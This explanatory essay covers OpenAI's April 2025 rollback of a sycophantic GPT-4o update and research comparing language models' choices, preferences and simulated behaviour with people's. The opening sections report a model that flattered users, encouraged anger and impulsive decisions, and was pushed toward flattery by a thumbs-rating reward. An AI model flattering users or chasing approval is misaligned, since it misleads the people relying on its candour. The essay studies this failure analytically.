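In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, says the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The second post also describes effects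 beyond flattery, such as encouraging anger and impulsive decisions.

Adding a reward based on users' thumbs ratings can tip a chatbot from candour to flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 2 points lower on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer still scores 0.2 higher overall. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. Paid labellers also tend to favour agreement, so the main reward may have done less to counter flattery than its designers hoped.

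OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the problem that reward caused. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI's test results had mostly looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. A user trial like this isn't an independent check, because it measures much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

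Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a release even when the ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try models early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

Training on long-term satisfaction would probably penalise flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they come to depend on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some of them because they missed the older model's warmth, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Their attachment was real and had lasted for months, but ratings can't show whether it was good for them.

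### What can users judge?

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users because paid labellers follow guidelines written by researchers, who may not know what people need. OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. The company wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Peng and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on the same amount of data was better when the reactions came from ten times as many users.

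The argument against training a chatbot on its users' reactions is that users can approve of an answer before they see its consequences. Engagement ranking on social media has the same problem, but a chatbot can also adapt what it says to the person's fears and beliefs.

I expect users' reactions to be most reliable when they can check the answer themselves, and the evidence mostly fits this. A programmer who runs the code and reports an error has found a mistake that a labeller might have missed. The simulated travellers couldn't see that their booking had failed, so their thumbs-up was no evidence that it had worked. Peng and colleagues' reward model, which learned largely from complaints and corrections, scored 69.7% on a test of ignoring style and length in favour of accuracy, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Meta's model, which learned from heart reactions,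 was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that developers should treat a specific correction, such as "that form is for hotel bookings", quite differently from a heart.

### Which chats can companies use?

Companies' terms affect whose reactions a model can learn from. In 2025 OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off, but excluded business customers' data by default. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make the whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. Google also used Gemini chats from personal accounts, some of which human reviewers read, to improve its models. Users could change a setting to stop Google from using their future chats this way.

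Before August 2025, Anthropic avoided training on most consumer chats. That month it began asking users of its personal plans for permission to train on their chats, and said that if they agreed, it would keep the chats for up to five years. The change did not apply to business plans.

These terms change often, but any opt-out leaves gaps in the data. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage has more reason than most to opt out, or to avoid rating the answer. Developers may therefore see the least data from conversations in which a user's momentary approval is least reliable.

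## How closely do models' choices match people's?

Psychologists have recorded millions of choices in experiments where people gamble, share money or learn by trial and error. Researchers can give a language model the same tasks and compare its choices with the participants', or train a model on the recorded choices.

### Training a model on experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) compiled Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the key presses, masking the loss on all other text, and named the resulting model Centaur. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

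The test used data from the 10% of participants held back from training. Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of specialised cognitive models, such as formulas for how people learn from rewards. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which there was a cognitive model.

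Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still predicted people's choices when the story was changed to one about magic carpets (60%, against 53% for Llama). Similar games in its training data had two options, but in one with three it reached 66%, against 54% for Llama and 38% for a cognitive model. On logic problems, which the training data left out, the improvement was only from 15% to 19%.

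The comparison with cognitive models gave Centaur an advantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, but in this comparison the models had to predict people they had never been fitted to. Centaur had to do this too, but it reads all of a participant's earlier choices and can adapt to them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises the comparison for also leaving out cognitive architectures, which are programs that simulate memory, attention and other processes together.

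### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out more often at first, then B does, and the person picks A for the first 50 choices and B for the last 50. A model that always predicts the previous choice will be right on 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the model plays by itself, starting with A, it will never switch to B.

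Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game like this by feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. The ordinary Llama model was worse at predicting choices but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this game came from a learning formula, not from people. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

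The two groups disagree about a third game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play it alone, and reported that its scores and amount of exploration were human-like. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more turns left. Both could be right, because Binz and colleagues measured how scores and exploration varied across whole runs, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur made the best choice at each turn. The second measure is closer to what psychologists designed the game to test.

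In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past key presses, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't truly understand the tasks.

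I think this conclusion is too strong. Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them. The order to answer J is also a strange test for a model trained to predict a participant, because the rest of the text shows the participant ignoring that order. A human asked to guess the next key press would ignore it too. Giving people and Centaur the same altered instructions, then letting both play, would be more informative.

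Other critics doubt that Centaur could explain human thought even if it passed such tests. According to Science (2025), they point out that it can recall far more digits and react far faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't amount to explaining it.

Prediction can still help people find explanations. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Another language model generated a possible explanation, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur's developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The developers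 changed the rule to weigh both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, and it then fitted the data about as well as Centaur while remaining easy to understand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this approach by having AI agents develop theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, then testing the theories on ten experiments with real people. According to its title, such theories can generalise to humans.

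### Models without special training

Most people who replace a human participant with a language model use an ordinary chatbot. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the chatbots were more altruistic than people. When breaking a moral rule would have produced a better outcome, they had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. A comparison of models with and without chatbot training suggested that this training was the likely source of these biases.

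For choices over time, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve:

present value = future amount / (1 + k × delay)

If k is 0.1 per month, $1,000 is worth $500 now if it arrives in 10 months and $143 if it arrives in 60. Under exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage every month, a sum that loses half its value in 10 months would be worth only $16 after 60. People often discount hyperbolically too, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't give people the same choices. GPT-4o's curve may therefore have the same shape as a typical person's but be much steeper or flatter. The main analysis also left out any model whose choices gave no consistent curve.

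Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They expanded their dataset to 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

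The difference is measured as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The difference has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. It was largest for language and reasoning tasks. This makes sense for reasoning, because developers train models to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure how far even the best model is from a person.

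Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur is a post-trained model, and its training improved the match with people by 0.28 on tasks it had not seen. The difference is that its developers trained it to do what people did, while chatbot developers train models to give answers people like.

### Do models have stable preferences?

We can only compare a model's preferences with people's if it has some that last from one question to the next. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. They treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

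P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts the result into a probability. It gives 50% when the means are equal and 84% when they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in less than 1% of the triples tested, compared with 25% for random choices. The utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

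*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found much less stability. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries. They also had models compare job applicants' letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions.

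People's survey answers also depend on wording and order. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with differences between countries, but not with how much people's answers would shift under the same changes. Their results are a good reason to distrust claims that a model has, say, Japanese values, but they don't show that models are less consistent than people.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the 500 outcomes are far apart in value, and a model needs only common knowledge to rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact. A larger model has more of this knowledge, so we would expect its choices to be more coherent even if it had only learned how people usually rank such things. The options in survey questions about values are closer together, so a small influence can change the answer. The methods also treat inconsistency differently. If a model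 always picks whichever option is labelled A, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, which hides the inconsistency.

The two studies disagree directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices about saving different numbers of people in different countries:

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, but added a "no preference" option. GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed it, the model's choices again ranked the countries.

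The ten-to-one figure may also make a mild tendency look extreme. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and the variances add up to 1. With equal numbers of lives, the model would choose Japan 68% of the time. But since 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46, it would take ten times as many American lives to make the choice even. The exchange rate is high partly because the number of lives has so little effect on the model's choices.

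However, the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o treats everyone equally. Post-training probably teaches it to say that all lives have equal value, and a person who says this may still favour some people when forced to choose. Researchers could test whether the ranking matters by having the model divide aid between places in a realistic task, without asking it to compare nationalities.

### Which people do models match?

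In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared how models and 60 demographic groups answered American opinion polls. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The match depended on the subject. Khan and colleagues note that two of these generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

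The same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's and people's answers to an international values survey. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (correlation −0.70). This suggests that models described as "human-like" often resemble Americans in particular, which is plausible given their training data and paid labellers.

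Asking a model to answer as someone from another country doesn't reliably fix this. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, although the real countries differ widely. Khan and colleagues found that, with a simple prompt, models were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were 1.9 times as far. A survey from another country would therefore predict opinion in Nigeria better than these models would. However, the human answers appear to be national averages, and a single Nigerian might also be quite far from the average.

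Language may also affect the match. The comparison of 37 countries found that models can give different answers about a government depending on the language. National averages can't show which social classes within a country a model resembles. Santurkar's results on income and education help with this, but the models tested are several generations old.

### The right average without the spread

Suppose 100 people each decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Sixty give $5 and forty give nothing, so the average is $3. A model that gives $3 every time matches the average, but nobody in the group gave $3. Someone who used the model to plan a fundraising campaign would expect a small gift from everyone, even though 40% would give nothing.

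A related problem is that post-trained models often make the most common choice too frequently. In the example, a model that gives $5 with 60% probability and nothing with 40% probability has an average loss of 0.67. If training sharpens these probabilities to 99% and 1%, the loss rises to 1.85. Both models still favour giving $5, so both score 60% if we count only how often their top prediction is right.

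The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues used this difference to check whether post-training had only made models too predictable. If it had, their top predictions should have been right at least as often as before. They were right less often, so post-training must also have changed which choices the models favour.

Other researchers have measured the loss of variety. In 2025 Peter West and Christopher Potts found that base models beat post-trained ones at tasks that need unpredictable answers. When asked for a random number, post-trained models picked 7 too often, and in some rock-paper-scissors situations their moves were almost completely predictable. The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests, an effect they called an "artificial hivemind". When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared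 time to a river or a weaver. A researcher who simulates a population with five different chatbots may therefore get much less variety than expected.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models give longer and less varied answers than people do. In all four evaluations, imitation training on human answers moved both length and variety towards human levels. Prompting the model to write like an ordinary Reddit user had a smaller or less consistent effect, as did DPO with human answers as the preferred ones.

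### Simulating people with base models

Kang and colleagues propose using base models to simulate people, because these models already contain a mixture of many writers. They compared simulated messages with real ones using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 where 1 means that two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, and instruction-tuned models scored much lower.

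The instruction-tuned models also revealed more of their wishes than people did. In one task, a traveller with a list of private wishes talks to an assistant who plans the trip. When the assistant asked how they were, the real person and the base model both said they were fine, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places that were Covid-friendly and had outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned models expressed about 3 to 7 wishes per message, compared with about one for people and base models. A company that tested its chatbot on such simulated customers would not find out whether it could cope with people who don't say what they want.

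Base models sometimes go off topic, so Kang and colleagues pair each one with an instruction-tuned model in what they call a *tandem model*. The base model writes several replies, and the instruction-tuned model picks one but can't rewrite it. Tandem models kept nearly all of the base models' variety and matched the order in which people make and answer requests more closely than either kind of model alone.

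Telling a model someone's age, sex and nationality does little to make its simulation more like that person. In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, adding such facts, and questionnaire answers where available, changed the match with individuals by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This fits Kang and colleagues' point that a short list of traits doesn't pick out one person. They prefer to give the model a life story or a sample of the person's own conversation.

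They also warn against relying on judges to decide whether a simulation is realistic. In one earlier study, judges who saw a person and a GPT model side by side took the model for the human about 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the judges could tell them apart but usually chose the wrong one as human. A model can win such a test by always giving the most typically human reply, but replies vary in any real group of people.

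Some human limits are hard for any of these models to simulate. Base models are trained on Wikipedia, so they have trouble answering as a pupil who hasn't read it, or making a pupil's mistakes as often as the pupil would. Their training text also records only what people write about their actions, and people often don't do what they say they will. A simulated passenger may say she will "never" book with the airline again, as the real passenger did, even though the real passenger may book again next month. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest asking simulated people what they have just done instead of what they will do.
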